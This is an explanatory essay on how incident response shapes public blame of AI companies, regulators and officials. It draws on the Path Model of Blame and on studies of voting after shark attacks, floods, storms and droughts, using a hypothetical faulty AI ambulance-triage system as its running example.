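# How incident response shapes public blame of AI companies and regulators

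## What blame is and how the public acts on it

Blame is the judgement that a person or organisation caused or allowed something bad and ought to have acted differently. After a flood, a factory accident or a data breach, people divide blame among companies, regulators and governments, and they now do the same when an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails. Psychologists, political scientists and lawyers who study this division disagree about how much it depends on the harm itself and how much on what organisations do once the harm has begun.

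In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI system that sorts emergency calls by urgency, and a state government buys it for every ambulance service in the state. To save money, the governor also removes the human dispatchers who used to check the sorting. One Monday the company installs an update, and the system starts rating some calls about strokes as minor. State law requires the health regulator to test each update before it goes live, but the regulator has a backlog and approves this one without testing it. An engineer at the company notices the fault on Wednesday. The company tells nobody outside for another week, and by then forty ambulances have arrived late and three patients have died.

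### Cause, duty, blame and payment

Most people would call the company, the regulator and the governor all "responsible" for those deaths, but they could mean several different things by it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these meanings using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

One meaning is simply causing the harm. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The update and the AI system both meet this definition. The governor's cut does too if a human dispatcher would have caught the calls, and so does the missed inspection if a proper one would have found the fault. Causation alone therefore rules out few candidates.

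Functional responsibility is the duty to prevent harm that an office or organisation has by law or role, whether or not it caused the harm. The regulator wrote none of the code, but the law required it to test the update. Porter and colleagues add that the holder of a duty should have the means to fulfil it, so the backlog is relevant. They argue that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

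Blame is the judgment people actually reach, and it may or may not fall on whoever deserves it. Separate rules determine who pays, so a company that a jury finds barely at fault can still owe nearly all the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American law. A victim loses $100,000, and a jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a rich defendant and 98% on a poor one. Under the rule of joint and several liability, the victim may collect $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. Under contributory negligence, the victim collects nothing because of their own 1% share of the fault.

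These distinctions affect how far one can trust a survey. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) leaves the word "responsibility" out of its theory because earlier researchers had used it to mean cause, duty, intention or blame. If a poll asks who was "responsible" for the ambulance deaths, respondents may be answering different questions.

### The Path Model of Blame

The theory that Malle and colleagues put forward, the Path Model of Blame, describes the steps by which a person gets from a bad event to a judgement of blame:

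1. The person notices an event that breaks a norm. Patients died waiting for an ambulance.
2. They ask whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, they may feel grief or anger, but they have no one to blame.
3. They ask whether that agent brought it about intentionally.
4. If the agent did, they look at the agent's reasons. Self-defence removes most of the blame for an injury, while greed or revenge adds to it.
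5. If the agent did not, they ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event, and then whether the agent had the capacity to do so. Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it.

Nobody in the ambulance case meant patients to die, so blame depends mostly on steps 1, 2, 3 and 5. The company clearly had an obligation, and its blame depends on whether ordinary testing would have exposed the fault. The regulator also had an obligation, but it can dispute whether it had the capacity to meet it. The governor's position is more awkward because, although the deaths were unintentional, removing the dispatchers was deliberate. A voter can treat the cut as a separate event and ask whether saving money justified it.

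Decent evidence suggests that people think in roughly this order. In experiments that Malle and colleagues describe, participants read about a bad event and could ask whatever they liked before assigning blame. They mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew someone had caused the event, and then about reasons if the act was intentional. The same pattern held when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information.

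Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on invented cases of unintended harm involving AI. They asked 199 American participants, acting as mock jurors, yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, intention, duty and capacity, and had them split the fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. When the model ranked one party above another, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. When it ranked two parties equally, their shares were within ten percentage points only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. The model therefore predicts fairly well who gets more blame, but poorly how much they get. Malle and colleagues concede that it makes no quantitative predictions.

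In laboratory studies, the severity of harm is only weakly related to how much people blame someone for it. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which severity correlated with blame at r = 0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in people's judgements. Part of this small effect may be reasonable inference, since a worse outcome is often a sign of greater carelessness. However, these studies mostly concern individuals in short written stories, and people may respond differently to a disaster that fills the news for weeks.

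In the main rival theory, the psychologist Mark Alicke holds that people often want to blame someone first and then bend the facts to fit. In one of Alicke's experiments, participants judged a speeding driver to be more the cause of the same crash when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have assumed the driver hiding cocaine was also driving less carefully, and the experiment did not measure what they assumed. Spellman takes a middle position in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, that blame and causal judgement may influence each other.

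Blame of AI companies is probably more prone to distortion than blame of neighbours or colleagues. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities normally press critics for evidence, but they do so less when the critic is anonymous, the exchange is online, or the accused belongs to an out-group. Much public comment on technology companies meets at least two of these conditions.

### Where a response can change the verdict

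Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, disclosing, explaining, compensating for and correcting a failure once it begins. The term comes from computer security, where many organisations follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Incident Response*, finalised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), describes a life cycle of detecting, responding and recovering, along with a need for continuous improvement. It treats preparation as a broader activity that supports the cycle but is not part of it. Engineers care most about finding and containing the fault, while the public mostly sees the disclosure, explanation and compensation.

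Under the Path Model, obligation and capacity concern what an agent should and could have done before the harm. A company's response can still affect blame if the harm continues after the company learns of the problem, as it did in the ambulance case. The company knew about the fault from Wednesday, so it could foresee every late ambulance after that, and it could have warned the state. It chose to stay silent, so anyone who learns of the lost week can ask why it kept quiet, rather than whether it could have prevented an accident. Few people will accept protecting sales as a reason.

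People can also judge from a company's response how careful it was before the incident. A company that finds a fault within hours was presumably monitoring its system, unlike one that learns of the fault from a newspaper. But a quick repair can also increase blame. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident after the researchers drew attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. By the same logic, a company that repairs its software in an hour shows that the repair was easy, so people may blame it more for not making the repair earlier.

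Explanations directly affect beliefs about duty and capacity, some more effectively than others. Malle and colleagues expect that denying a duty will usually fail. Pleading ignorance is common but often insufficient, unless the speaker can show some effort to find out. The regulator's backlog would be a better excuse if the regulator had asked for more inspectors and the governor had refused. Four studies by Monroe and Malle offer encouraging evidence for anyone with a true excuse. People lowered their blame on hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it on hearing aggravating ones, and they ended at the same average level as people who had heard everything at the start. It is unclear whether voters or angry customers revise their views as evenly.

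Malle and colleagues treat apology and compensation as steps that repair a relationship after blame, often through forgiveness. A bereaved family could accept a settlement and an apology but still think the company just as much at fault, so a drop in punishment does not always mean a drop in blame.

### What the public can do about it

People who blame an organisation can punish it in four main ways. They can vote against the officials in charge, stop buying from the company, or, as jurors, find it at fault and set the damages. They can also support stricter regulation, which applies to a whole industry, including firms that did nothing wrong.

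Other institutions stand between the failure and the penalty. *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises* (Kuipers and Brändström) groups them as the media, accident investigators, courts and political inquiries. Debate in all of them tends to centre on how the crisis could have happened, whether the response was good enough, and what should change. They work at very different speeds. Investigators usually finish within a year or two. The federal court settlement over BP's 2010 oil spill came in 2016, and the litigation over the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India lasted more than twenty years. A customer can leave the same afternoon knowing only the first news reports, while a juror may hear evidence gathered over years about who knew what.

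Each penalty also reaches only some of the parties. Companies and most regulators do not stand for election, although some American states elect their insurance and utility commissioners. In the ambulance case, a voter who is angry with the health regulator can act against it only through the governor, who may dismiss its head, cut its budget or give it more inspectors. The patients cannot stop buying from the company, because the state was its customer. Findings about votes therefore apply only indirectly to companies and appointed regulators, and a finding that customers forgive a company that apologizes promptly does not show that voters will.

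### Voting on past results

Much of the best evidence on blame after disasters still comes from elections, because they record what large numbers of people did, not just what they told researchers. Retrospective voting means voting for or against those in office based on how things went under them. The incumbent is the official or party in office when the failure happens.

The idea that voters judge officials on past results has two classic forms. In the simpler one, usually credited to the American political scientist V. O. Key, voters reward good results and punish bad ones, and they don't need to know anything about policy to do so. Officials who expect to lose their jobs after a disaster have a reason to try to prevent it. Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) also describes a more forward-looking voter, who uses the past as evidence of how an official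 will perform in future. This voter is trying to select a competent leader, and punishment is a by-product.

Some invented numbers show how selection would work. Suppose that half of all governors are competent, and that a failure like the ambulance deaths happens under 10% of competent governors and 30% of incompetent ones. A voter who sees the failure should lower the chance that the governor is competent from 50% to 25%. Suppose also that competent governors respond quickly to 80% of failures and incompetent ones to 40%. A quick response then raises the chance to 40%, and a slow one lowers it to 10%. Even after a quick response, the governor looks less likely to be competent than an untried challenger, whose chance is 50%. A quick response would have to be three times as common among competent governors as among incompetent ones to bring the chance back to 50%.

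If failures struck competent and incompetent governors equally often, voters could learn about a governor's competence only from the response. Punishing officials for such a failure would also give them no useful incentive, since they could not have prevented it. This is why political scientists are so interested in disasters. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) describes how the debate has shifted from whether voters know enough to whether they are rational enough. *Retrospective Voting Reconsidered* (Healy and Malhotra, 2013) reviews the research and concludes that retrospective voters sometimes, but not always, create effective incentives.

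Good and bad results do not occur at random, so researchers who study past elections typically cannot separate an incumbent's contribution from events the incumbent did not control. *Quality Control*, a short book on this kind of voting, gives this difficulty as one argument for experiments.

This work has produced three rival accounts of how voters respond to harm. Blind retrospection means that voters punish incumbents for harm whether or not the incumbents could have prevented or reduced it, so the governor would lose votes over the deaths however the state reacted. Attentive retrospection means that voters judge incumbents by what they did about the harm. *The Politics of Disaster Relief* (Oliver and Reeves 2015) reports research along these lines, in which citizens reward relief spending and punish slow responses regardless of how well officials had prepared. Partisan retrospection means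 that voters judge the same event differently depending on whether the incumbent belongs to their party, so the governor's supporters would blame the company for the lost week while opponents would point to the missing dispatchers.

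## The view that voters punish harm whatever officials did

The political scientists Achen and Bartels (2016) make the best-known case for blind retrospection in a chapter of that name in their book *Democracy for Realists*. They question whether the link between the economy and the vote shows, as earlier scholars thought, that voters sensibly keep governments that deliver prosperity and remove those that don't. It shows this only if voters can separate what a government achieved from what merely happened while it was in office. Natural disasters are a better test of this than economic results because they are much closer to pure luck. If voters punish a president for a disaster, they may well be making the same mistake about recessions, and elections will remove unlucky leaders along with bad ones.

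Achen and Bartels argue that voters punish the government for a misfortune only when people are in real distress and some politician or group has turned that distress into a complaint against the government. They found no punishment in two historical cases where nobody explicitly blamed the incumbent.

### Sharks, droughts and tornadoes

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people on and near the New Jersey shore. President Woodrow Wilson was up for re-election that November. *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (Achen and Bartels, 2018) gives three reasons for choosing this unusual case. The attacks drove visitors away, and resorts reported average vacancies of 75% at the height of the season. The attacks also caused a national sensation, since most scientists had believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked. Finally, critics explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem.

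Achen and Bartels measured the effect by comparing Wilson's share of the vote in 1916 with his share in 1912 across 20 of New Jersey's 21 counties. They adjusted separately for urban counties with strong party machines, the local organisations that gave immigrants jobs and help and expected their votes in return. Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the four shore counties than his results elsewhere would predict. They also compared beach towns in Ocean County, one of the four, with nearby mainland towns and found a loss of about 10 points.

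They had much more data on droughts and floods, covering 26 presidential elections across the twentieth century. In most of those elections, voters in unusually dry or wet places turned against the president's party, although the size of the penalty varied widely. In *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, Healy and Malhotra (2010) also found that the president's party lost votes where tornadoes had caused economic damage. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves found a penalty for severe weather too, but it was much smaller than the effect of how officials responded.

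### The dispute over the sharks

Fowler and Hall (2016) tested the famous shark result in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* They first examined every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States between 1872 and 2012, 97 in all. On average, an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

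They then re-ran the New Jersey county analysis in 396 ways, varying which counties counted as affected, which to leave out and how to allow for party machines. The estimated loss was smaller than the original in 91% of these versions. In 74% it was not statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce a result that large more than 5% of the time. The town-level result depended heavily on leaving out one borough, Seaside Park. Including it cut the estimated loss in their replication from 12.8 points to 5.6. When they compared beach and mainland towns in all four shore counties, Wilson's estimated loss became a gain of 0.4 points.

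Fowler and Hall's last test was a placebo test, which applies the same method where the supposed cause is absent. They found 593 cases in which a state voted in a presidential election without a recent fatal shark attack, and compared coastal with inland counties in each. The difference was statistically significant in 27% of the cases, whereas a reliable test would have found a significant difference in about 5%.

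Achen and Bartels reply that most shark attacks are irrelevant to their argument, because they neither ruin a tourist season nor lead anyone to blame the president. They also say that many of the 396 versions misrepresent New Jersey politics, and that some treat Hudson County, a place of docks and warehouses, as if it had beach tourism. When Achen and Bartels controlled for the urban and immigrant vote in several other ways, the loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points.

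The argument over Seaside Park depends on where a few dozen people voted in 1912. They lived next door in Seaside Heights, which was not yet a borough and legally belonged to a township on the mainland. Fowler and Hall assumed that they voted in the township. Achen and Bartels found that getting there would have taken a rail journey of more than 11 miles with two connections, and that the township had no list of voters for the area. They conclude that these people voted in Seaside Park, so the borough's totals for 1912 and 1916 cover different electorates. Achen and Bartels are probably right about this, but the finding is fragile either way because one small borough can halve it.

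Achen and Bartels' answer to the placebo test is weaker. They say that coastal counties often vote differently for familiar reasons, and that critics should name the reason in New Jersey in 1916. But an unknown local cause can distort a comparison as easily as a known one. By Achen and Bartels' own reading of the placebo figures, a significant fall in the coastal vote would occur about one time in seven without any shark attacks, which is a high rate for a finding about one stretch of coast in one election. The evidence on droughts and floods is stronger, since it covers many elections and Fowler and Hall did not challenge it.

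### Hoover and the Mississippi flood

Wilson's critics accused him of failing to deal with the sharks, so his losses can't show whether a good response would have protected him. The Mississippi flood of 1927 is a better test. The river burst its levees, covered more than 26,000 square miles, and drove over 750,000 people from their homes. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce under President Calvin Coolidge, ran the relief effort with the Red Cross. The effort provided $32 million, equivalent to $438 million in 2015, and reached more than 120,000 families. Newspapers gave Hoover the credit, and his 1928 presidential campaign made a film called *Herbert Hoover, Master of Emergencies*.

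Heersink, Peterson and Jenkins (2017), in *Disasters and Elections*, measured how the Republican vote changed between 1924 and 1928 in 98 flooded southern counties and about 900 others. After adjusting for the counties' racial and religious make-up, they estimate that the flood lowered Hoover's vote share by 10.8 percentage points in the flooded counties. Because those counties might already have been on a different trend, they also compared each one with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other counties whose Republican vote had followed the same path since 1896. By this comparison, Hoover won 25.2% of the two-party vote in the flooded counties, 19.8 points less than the 45% he could have expected.

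They measured the flood by the share of each county's people it affected, as recorded by the Red Cross. Because relief closely followed need, this number also indicates how much aid a county received, so the estimates combine the effects of the damage and the relief. Suppose the damage alone lowered Hoover's support by 25 points and gratitude for the aid raised it by 14. The net loss would be 11 points, the same as if the damage had lowered his support by 11 and voters had ignored the aid. The study therefore shows that an energetic response did not prevent Hoover from losing votes, but it can't show that the response won him none. Testing that would require badly flooded counties that received little help, and there were few because relief was distributed fairly.

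The pattern across counties also fits the blind view poorly. If voters punish harm whatever officials did, Hoover should have lost the most support in the worst-hit counties. By the first method, he lost about 13 points in the most lightly flooded counties, but the researchers could not distinguish his loss from zero where the flood affected at least half the population. The extra aid may have made up for the extra damage. But the synthetic controls give losses of 16 to 24 points at every level of flooding, with no clear trend, so the difference between lightly and heavily flooded counties may not be real.

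The 1928 election was also unusual because the Democrat, Al Smith, was the first Catholic major-party presidential nominee, and many white voters in counties with large black populations feared that Hoover was soft on segregation. Black residents made up 44.5% of the average flooded county and 26.8% of the average unflooded one. The researchers adjusted for this, but their estimates ranged from 10.8 to 19.8 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Most of the flooded South was also hostile to any Republican, which may matter because Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections*, found that damage from Hurricane Sandy hurt Barack Obama only in counties that had opposed him before.

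### Why a rational voter might still punish

Hoover's losses look like a mistake by voters only if a flood gives them no reason to think worse of the party in power. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue that disasters often do give voters such a reason. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Politicians differ in quality, and voters can't observe quality directly.
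2. Voters want to select the better candidate for the next term, not to punish anyone.
3. The damage a hurricane does depends partly on preparation, and good politicians prepare better.
4. In a quiet year voters learn little about those preparations. After a hurricane they can see whether the drains and the evacuation plan worked.
5. Voters start out believing that the incumbent is probably better than the challenger.

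If all five conditions hold, hurricanes will on average reduce incumbents' chances of reelection, even though no voter blames anyone for the weather. An incumbent who starts ahead would have won anyway, so only bad news about preparations can change the result.

As an invented example, suppose 100 cities each have a mayor with a 70% chance of being good and a challenger with a 50% chance. Suppose also that 90% of good mayors prepare properly for hurricanes, and 30% of bad ones do. If no hurricane comes, voters learn nothing about their mayors and re-elect all 100.

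Now suppose a hurricane hits every city. Of the 70 good mayors, 63 had prepared, and so had 9 of the 30 bad ones. Voters in those 72 cities should put the chance that their mayor is good at 63 in 72, or 87.5%, and re-elect the mayor. In the other 28 cities, only 7 mayors are good, so voters there should lower their estimate to 25% and choose the challenger. The re-election rate falls from 100% to 72%, and 7 good mayors lose their jobs. But the average estimate across all 100 cities is still 70%, as it was before the storm, because 72 mayors are now rated at 87.5% and 28 at 25%. A researcher who saw only the election results could easily conclude that voters punish mayors for bad weather.

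The result depends on voters favoring the incumbent beforehand. If each mayor had only a 30% chance of being good, voters would replace all of them in a year without a hurricane. After a hurricane, 48 would turn out to have prepared, and voters would raise their estimate of the chance that each of those mayors is good to about 56% and keep them. A disaster can therefore give unpopular incumbents a rare chance to prove themselves.

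It also depends on disasters making competence easier to see. In the simplest model, the result that voters experience equals the politician's quality, minus the severity of the disaster, plus luck. Rational voters can then add the severity back, so disasters have no effect on elections. The usual claim that punishment after a disaster proves voters irrational relies on this assumption. Ashworth and colleagues instead raise quality minus severity to a power *k* before adding luck. Suppose a good politician has a quality of 1.5 and a bad one 1.0. With *k* at one half, the gap between their results is about 0.22 with no disaster and 0.71 after a disaster of severity 1, so voters can tell them apart more easily. With *k* above 1, a disaster shrinks the gap. That might happen if good politicians mainly stand out by attracting investment, and a disaster drives investors away whoever is in charge.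 An incumbent who starts ahead would then gain from the disaster, because voters would learn less.

The argument shows only that a drop in the incumbent's vote after a disaster can't settle whether voters are rational. Its authors say the finding that relief softens the drop can't settle this either. The argument seems to fit some cases better than others. Voters in 1928 may have taken the burst levees as evidence of how the Coolidge administration had governed, although election returns can't confirm this. It is harder to think what a voter in 1916 could have expected a president to do to prepare for shark attacks.

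### Football

A cleaner test of blind retrospection would use an event from which voters can learn nothing about government. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010) used college football games in *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*. When the local team won in the ten days before an election, the incumbent gained 1.61 percentage points in races for president, senator and governor, and more where the team had stronger support. Mood is the likely explanation, because irrelevant events had less effect on people's opinions in a survey experiment that made them more aware of the reasons for their current state of mind.

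This finding has also been disputed. Fowler and Hall cite a 2015 reanalysis by Fowler and Pablo Montagnes, which concluded that the pattern most likely arose by chance. Achen and Bartels answer that several studies with other data and designs support the original result, including one on professional sports and mayoral elections. *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events* supports the sceptics.

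Even if we accept the football findings, they are weak evidence about blame after a serious failure. The effect is small. It also weakens once people notice where their mood comes from, and someone whose father waited forty minutes for an ambulance already knows why they are angry.

### What this view predicts after an AI failure

In the invented ambulance case, an AI system rated stroke calls as minor after a faulty update, and three patients died. Suppose the governor had suspended the system within an hour of hearing about it, brought back the human dispatchers and compensated the families. On the blind view, the governor would still lose votes, as Hoover did after a much larger relief effort. The loss would probably be far smaller than Hoover's, since forty late ambulances affect fewer households than a flood. It would also depend on whether opponents persuaded voters to blame the governor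 for the deaths, which should not be hard because the governor chose to remove the dispatchers.

Rational learning can lead to the same forecast. The deaths would draw attention to the missing dispatchers and the regulator's failure to test the update, which few voters would otherwise have noticed. A fast response may count in the governor's favour, but it can't undo what voters have learned about the preparations.

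The two explanations give different predictions when the government had prepared well. Suppose the regulator had tested the update thoroughly and the dispatchers were still at their desks, but neither caught a fault that nobody could have foreseen. Voters who were learning from the event would think no worse of the governor once they knew this, and might think better, while voters who were punishing blindly would still turn against the governor.

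## The view that voters judge the response

To find out whether relief wins votes, researchers need to compare places with similar damage but different treatment. There were few such places in the Mississippi flood, but Gasper and Reeves found them in the American system of federal disaster aid. A governor asks the president for a disaster declaration, which releases federal money, and the president alone decides whether to grant it. Researchers call a refusal a turn-down.

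One of their examples is Rose and Jim Keith, whose house in Pontiac, Illinois, flooded in early 2008. Governor Rod Blagojevich requested a disaster declaration for their county, and President George W. Bush refused. Mrs Keith accepted that the river had done the damage, but she was angry "because of the help that is not being given to us". The Keiths would turn against both men's parties if they voted blindly, but if they voted attentively they would credit the governor for asking and punish the president's party for refusing.

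### Damage, aid and refusals in American counties

Gasper and Reeves tested three hypotheses:

- **Outcome:** voters punish governors and presidents for the damage itself.
- **Action:** voters reward both officials when the governor requests a declaration and the president grants it.
- **Intent:** after a turn-down, voters reward the governor for trying and punish the president for refusing.

The hypothesis about intent assumes the most about voters. No money arrives after a request is turned down, so voters have to learn who asked and who refused from the news or from politicians.

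The data cover more than 3,100 counties, in elections for governor from 1970 to 2006 and for president from 1972 to 2004. Gasper and Reeves left out races in which the sitting governor was not running. For the six months before each election, they recorded the property damage from severe weather, the number of declarations covering the county, and the number of turn-downs in the state. Their full model is roughly:

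incumbent's vote share = *a* × ln(damage per 10,000 residents) + *b* × declarations + *c* × turn-downs + controls

The controls include earlier votes, median income, and fixed effects for each county and year. In effect, the model compares each county with itself at other elections, after removing nationwide shifts in each election year.

A declaration is associated with a vote share about 4.0 percentage points higher for the governor and 0.5 points higher for the president. A turn-down is associated with a share 2.7 points higher for the governor and 0.9 points lower for the president. Damage lowers the vote for both (*a* is −0.132 for governors and −0.025 for presidents).

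Take a county with $20,000 of damage per 10,000 residents, or two dollars a head. The natural logarithm of 20,000 is about 9.9, so the damage alone costs the governor 0.132 × 9.9, or about 1.3 points, and the president about 0.25. Adding the effect of what the two officials did gives the net change in each one's vote:

| What happens after the storm | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|
| The governor does not ask for aid | −1.31 | −0.25 |
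| The president grants the request | +2.68 | +0.27 |
| The president refuses the request | +1.34 | −1.19 |

Even when the president refuses, the governor does better with voters than in a year without a storm. The refusal hurts the president almost four times as much as the storm does.

Because the model uses the logarithm of damage, ten times as much damage would take only another 0.3 points from the governor. For governors, the gain from a declaration exceeds the loss from damage in every case in the data. For presidents it usually does, but once Gasper and Reeves allow for uncertainty, damage could outweigh the declaration in about 13% of cases. The model also implies that a governor loses a full point over twenty cents of damage per resident, which is hard to believe. The estimates for damage are probably only rough averages.

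### How far to trust the numbers

The four-point gain for governors depends heavily on a small group of counties. In a supplementary analysis, Gasper and Reeves separated counties with one declaration from those with several. A single declaration gained the governor 0.9 points and more than one gained 13.7, but only about 1% of cases had more than one. With these estimates, a governor who secured a single declaration in the worked case would lose about 0.3 points instead of gaining 2.7. The president would do slightly better than in the table, since a single declaration also gained the president 0.9 points.

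The results also depend on the choice of a six-month window. When Gasper and Reeves used a three-month window, governors gained 5.1 points from a declaration and 6.9 from a turn-down. With a twelve-month window, those gains fell to 2.5 and 2.0. Voters' short memories could explain the drop. The results for the president are less consistent. A declaration brought no gain over three months, a turn-down caused no measurable loss over twelve, and damage over twelve months was associated with slightly more votes for the president's party.

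That last result makes it doubtful that voters punish presidents for bad weather at all. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that damage did not affect presidential votes, although voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Since the penalty in the worked case is only a quarter of a point, the two studies differ on whether a very small effect is zero. They differ more seriously on governors, who got no reward for federal aid in Healy and Malhotra's data.

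The governor's gain from a turn-down is the most surprising finding, but it is less certain than it first appears. When Gasper and Reeves let the effect vary with damage, a turn-down was worth 5.8 points to the governor in counties with no damage, but only 0.6 in a county with $20,000 of damage per 10,000 residents. If flood victims were crediting the governor for trying, the gain should be largest where the damage was worst. The gain also disappeared when the governor and president came from different parties. Every county in a state was given the same turn-down value, so a few governors who were popular for other reasons could account for much of the result. The president's penalty grows with the damage, which is closer to what the attentive view predicts.

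Two further cautions apply to the coefficients. First, declarations are unusual, so the four points are not a routine source of votes. Most counties go from one election to the next without a declaration, and a single one is about three times the typical variation within a county after the model accounts for county and year. Second, declarations are not random. Presidents give them more readily to battleground states, and a governor who gets aid quickly may also be good at other parts of the job. In presidential election years, declarations were associated with a loss of 2.0 points for governors, compared with a gain of 5.2 in other years, and attentive voting does not obviously explain the difference.

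I would therefore trust the direction of the president's penalty for refusing aid more than the size of any of these effects.

### Tornadoes, the Elbe and the Indian monsoon

Evidence from other disasters mostly supports this view. In Healy and Malhotra's tornado study, the president's party appeared to lose votes over damage only where no disaster declaration followed. Presidents presumably issue declarations after the worst tornadoes, so if voters punished harm regardless of the response, the party should have lost more votes where there was a declaration. Voters also did not punish the party for tornado deaths, which governments can probably do little to prevent. This is weaker evidence, because deaths are much rarer than damage and a real penalty for them would be harder to detect.

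The largest reward from voters for a response comes from Germany. In August 2002 the Elbe flooded, just over a month before a federal election that most observers expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats to lose. The government sent about 45,000 soldiers, began paying victims within days of announcing emergency aid, and set up a relief fund of €7.1 billion. The fund covered 78% of the direct damage, compared with an average of about 45% after major floods and earthquakes between 1990 and 2000.

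Bechtel and Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, compared the 29 flooded electoral districts with the other 270. Between 1994 and 1998, the Social Democrats' share rose by about 4.6 points in both groups. Between 1998 and 2002, it fell by about 3 points in the unflooded districts and rose by about 4 in the flooded ones, a difference of 7.1 points. About 2 points of this advantage remained in the 2005 election, and by 2009 the researchers could no longer reliably distinguish it from zero.

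Schröder's opposition to the American-led war in Iraq seems a less likely explanation for his party's gains than the flood, although most of the flooded districts were in the former East Germany, where that position might have been especially popular. In August about 15% of eastern voters named the flood among the country's three most important problems, and only about 1% named Iraq. The gains also shrank with distance from the flooded rivers, even within eastern states.

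Like the study of Hoover, this one measures the combined effect of a flood and the response to it, but Hoover lost votes and Schröder gained them. German victims were compensated for much of their loss and voted within weeks, while Hoover's voters had more than a year to forget the relief effort. Either difference could explain the contrasting results. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard their estimate as an upper limit because the aid was unusually large, easy to credit to the government and fresh in voters' minds.

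People may also reward aid that they think is fair, whether or not they receive any. In a survey experiment with American citizens, Bechtel and Mannino (*Retrospection, Fairness, and Economic Shocks*, 2017) found that people's preferred distribution of relief depended strongly on how badly a disaster had affected the recipients and how much they needed help.

In India, a good response recovered much less. Cole, Healy and Werker (2012), in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?*, studied more than 21,000 contests in state elections between 1977 and 1999. Harvests were best when the monsoon brought somewhat more rain than usual. For each standard deviation that rainfall departed from that optimum, crop value fell by about 5% and the ruling coalition lost 3.25 points. Governments that raised relief spending by the average amount won back about half a point, or roughly one-seventh of the loss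 by the researchers' calculation. Doubling that increase would have recovered about a quarter of the loss.

Cole and colleagues explain how even sensible voters could behave this way. In one version of their model:

income = ability + (1 − ability) × weather shock + luck

Ability runs from 0 to 1, and the shock from −1 to 0. After a shock of −0.5, voters lose 0.1 under a government with an ability of 0.8 and 0.4 under one with an ability of 0.2. Voters who can't tell how much of their loss came from the weather will lower their opinion of both governments, but less for the abler one.

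The timing of these effects is harder to reconcile with careful judgement by voters. Rainfall and relief spending in the year before an election affected the vote, but rainfall and relief spending a year earlier had no detectable effect. A government's ability would have to change very quickly for the older evidence to be worthless. The estimate for relief is less certain than the one for rain, because spending figures exist only for whole states, and because governments that spend more on relief may be more competent in general.

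Indian voters aimed their anger at the government responsible for relief. Local incumbents from the ruling coalition lost about 2.2 points for each standard deviation of bad rainfall, while incumbents from opposition parties gained about 2. If voters had simply punished whoever represented them, both groups would have lost support.

### Mayors and the last three months

In *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025) examined 10,918 candidate records from American mayoral elections between 1989 and 2021. Disasters at any time in the year before an election had no statistically significant average effect on incumbents' results, but disasters in the final three months were associated with a gain for incumbents of up to 6.4 points.

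The 6.4 points are the difference between a disaster's effect on incumbents and its effect on other candidates. In the same model, the effect on other candidates is a drop of 2.2 points, so the estimated gain for an incumbent who faced a disaster is about 4.2 points, compared with an incumbent who didn't. With a broader comparison group, the estimated gain is about 4.5 points.

Even this smaller gain is some evidence against the blind view. But it is little help in telling whether voters judged the response, because the study did not measure what any mayor did. It also recorded disasters by state, so a flood in one part of Texas counts for every mayor in Texas. Taheri Hosseinkhani argues that such imprecision makes the effect look smaller than it is. That may be right, but voters in an undamaged city had no local response to judge and may simply have rallied behind whoever was in charge.

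### Why a change in votes is not a change in blame

Few Germans can have blamed Schröder for the flood itself, so the response had little blame to remove. Much of the seven-point gain was probably credit for the help. Voters can give that credit without changing their minds about who caused the harm or who should have prevented it.

Interviews after Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965 show that people can vote the same way for different reasons, which election returns alone can't distinguish. Gasper and Reeves recount that the mayor did no worse in flooded precincts than in dry ones. Some voters did not know who should have built better levees, and others thought the mayor had been unlucky. Some may have been grateful that he had personally rescued people from their rooftops.

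A change in votes is also a poor measure of how much blame has changed. A four-point gain can come from four voters in every hundred switching sides. Those voters may have been nearly undecided and changed their view of the official only slightly, while loyal supporters and opponents may change theirs a great deal and still vote as before.

A mayor's vote share can rise even when no one blames the mayor any less. Suppose 100 people plan to vote and 50 of them support the mayor. If a flood keeps four of the mayor's critics at home, the mayor gets 50 votes out of 96, a gain of about two points. This could have happened in the mayoral study, where disasters in the year before an election were associated with a 1.4-point fall in turnout.

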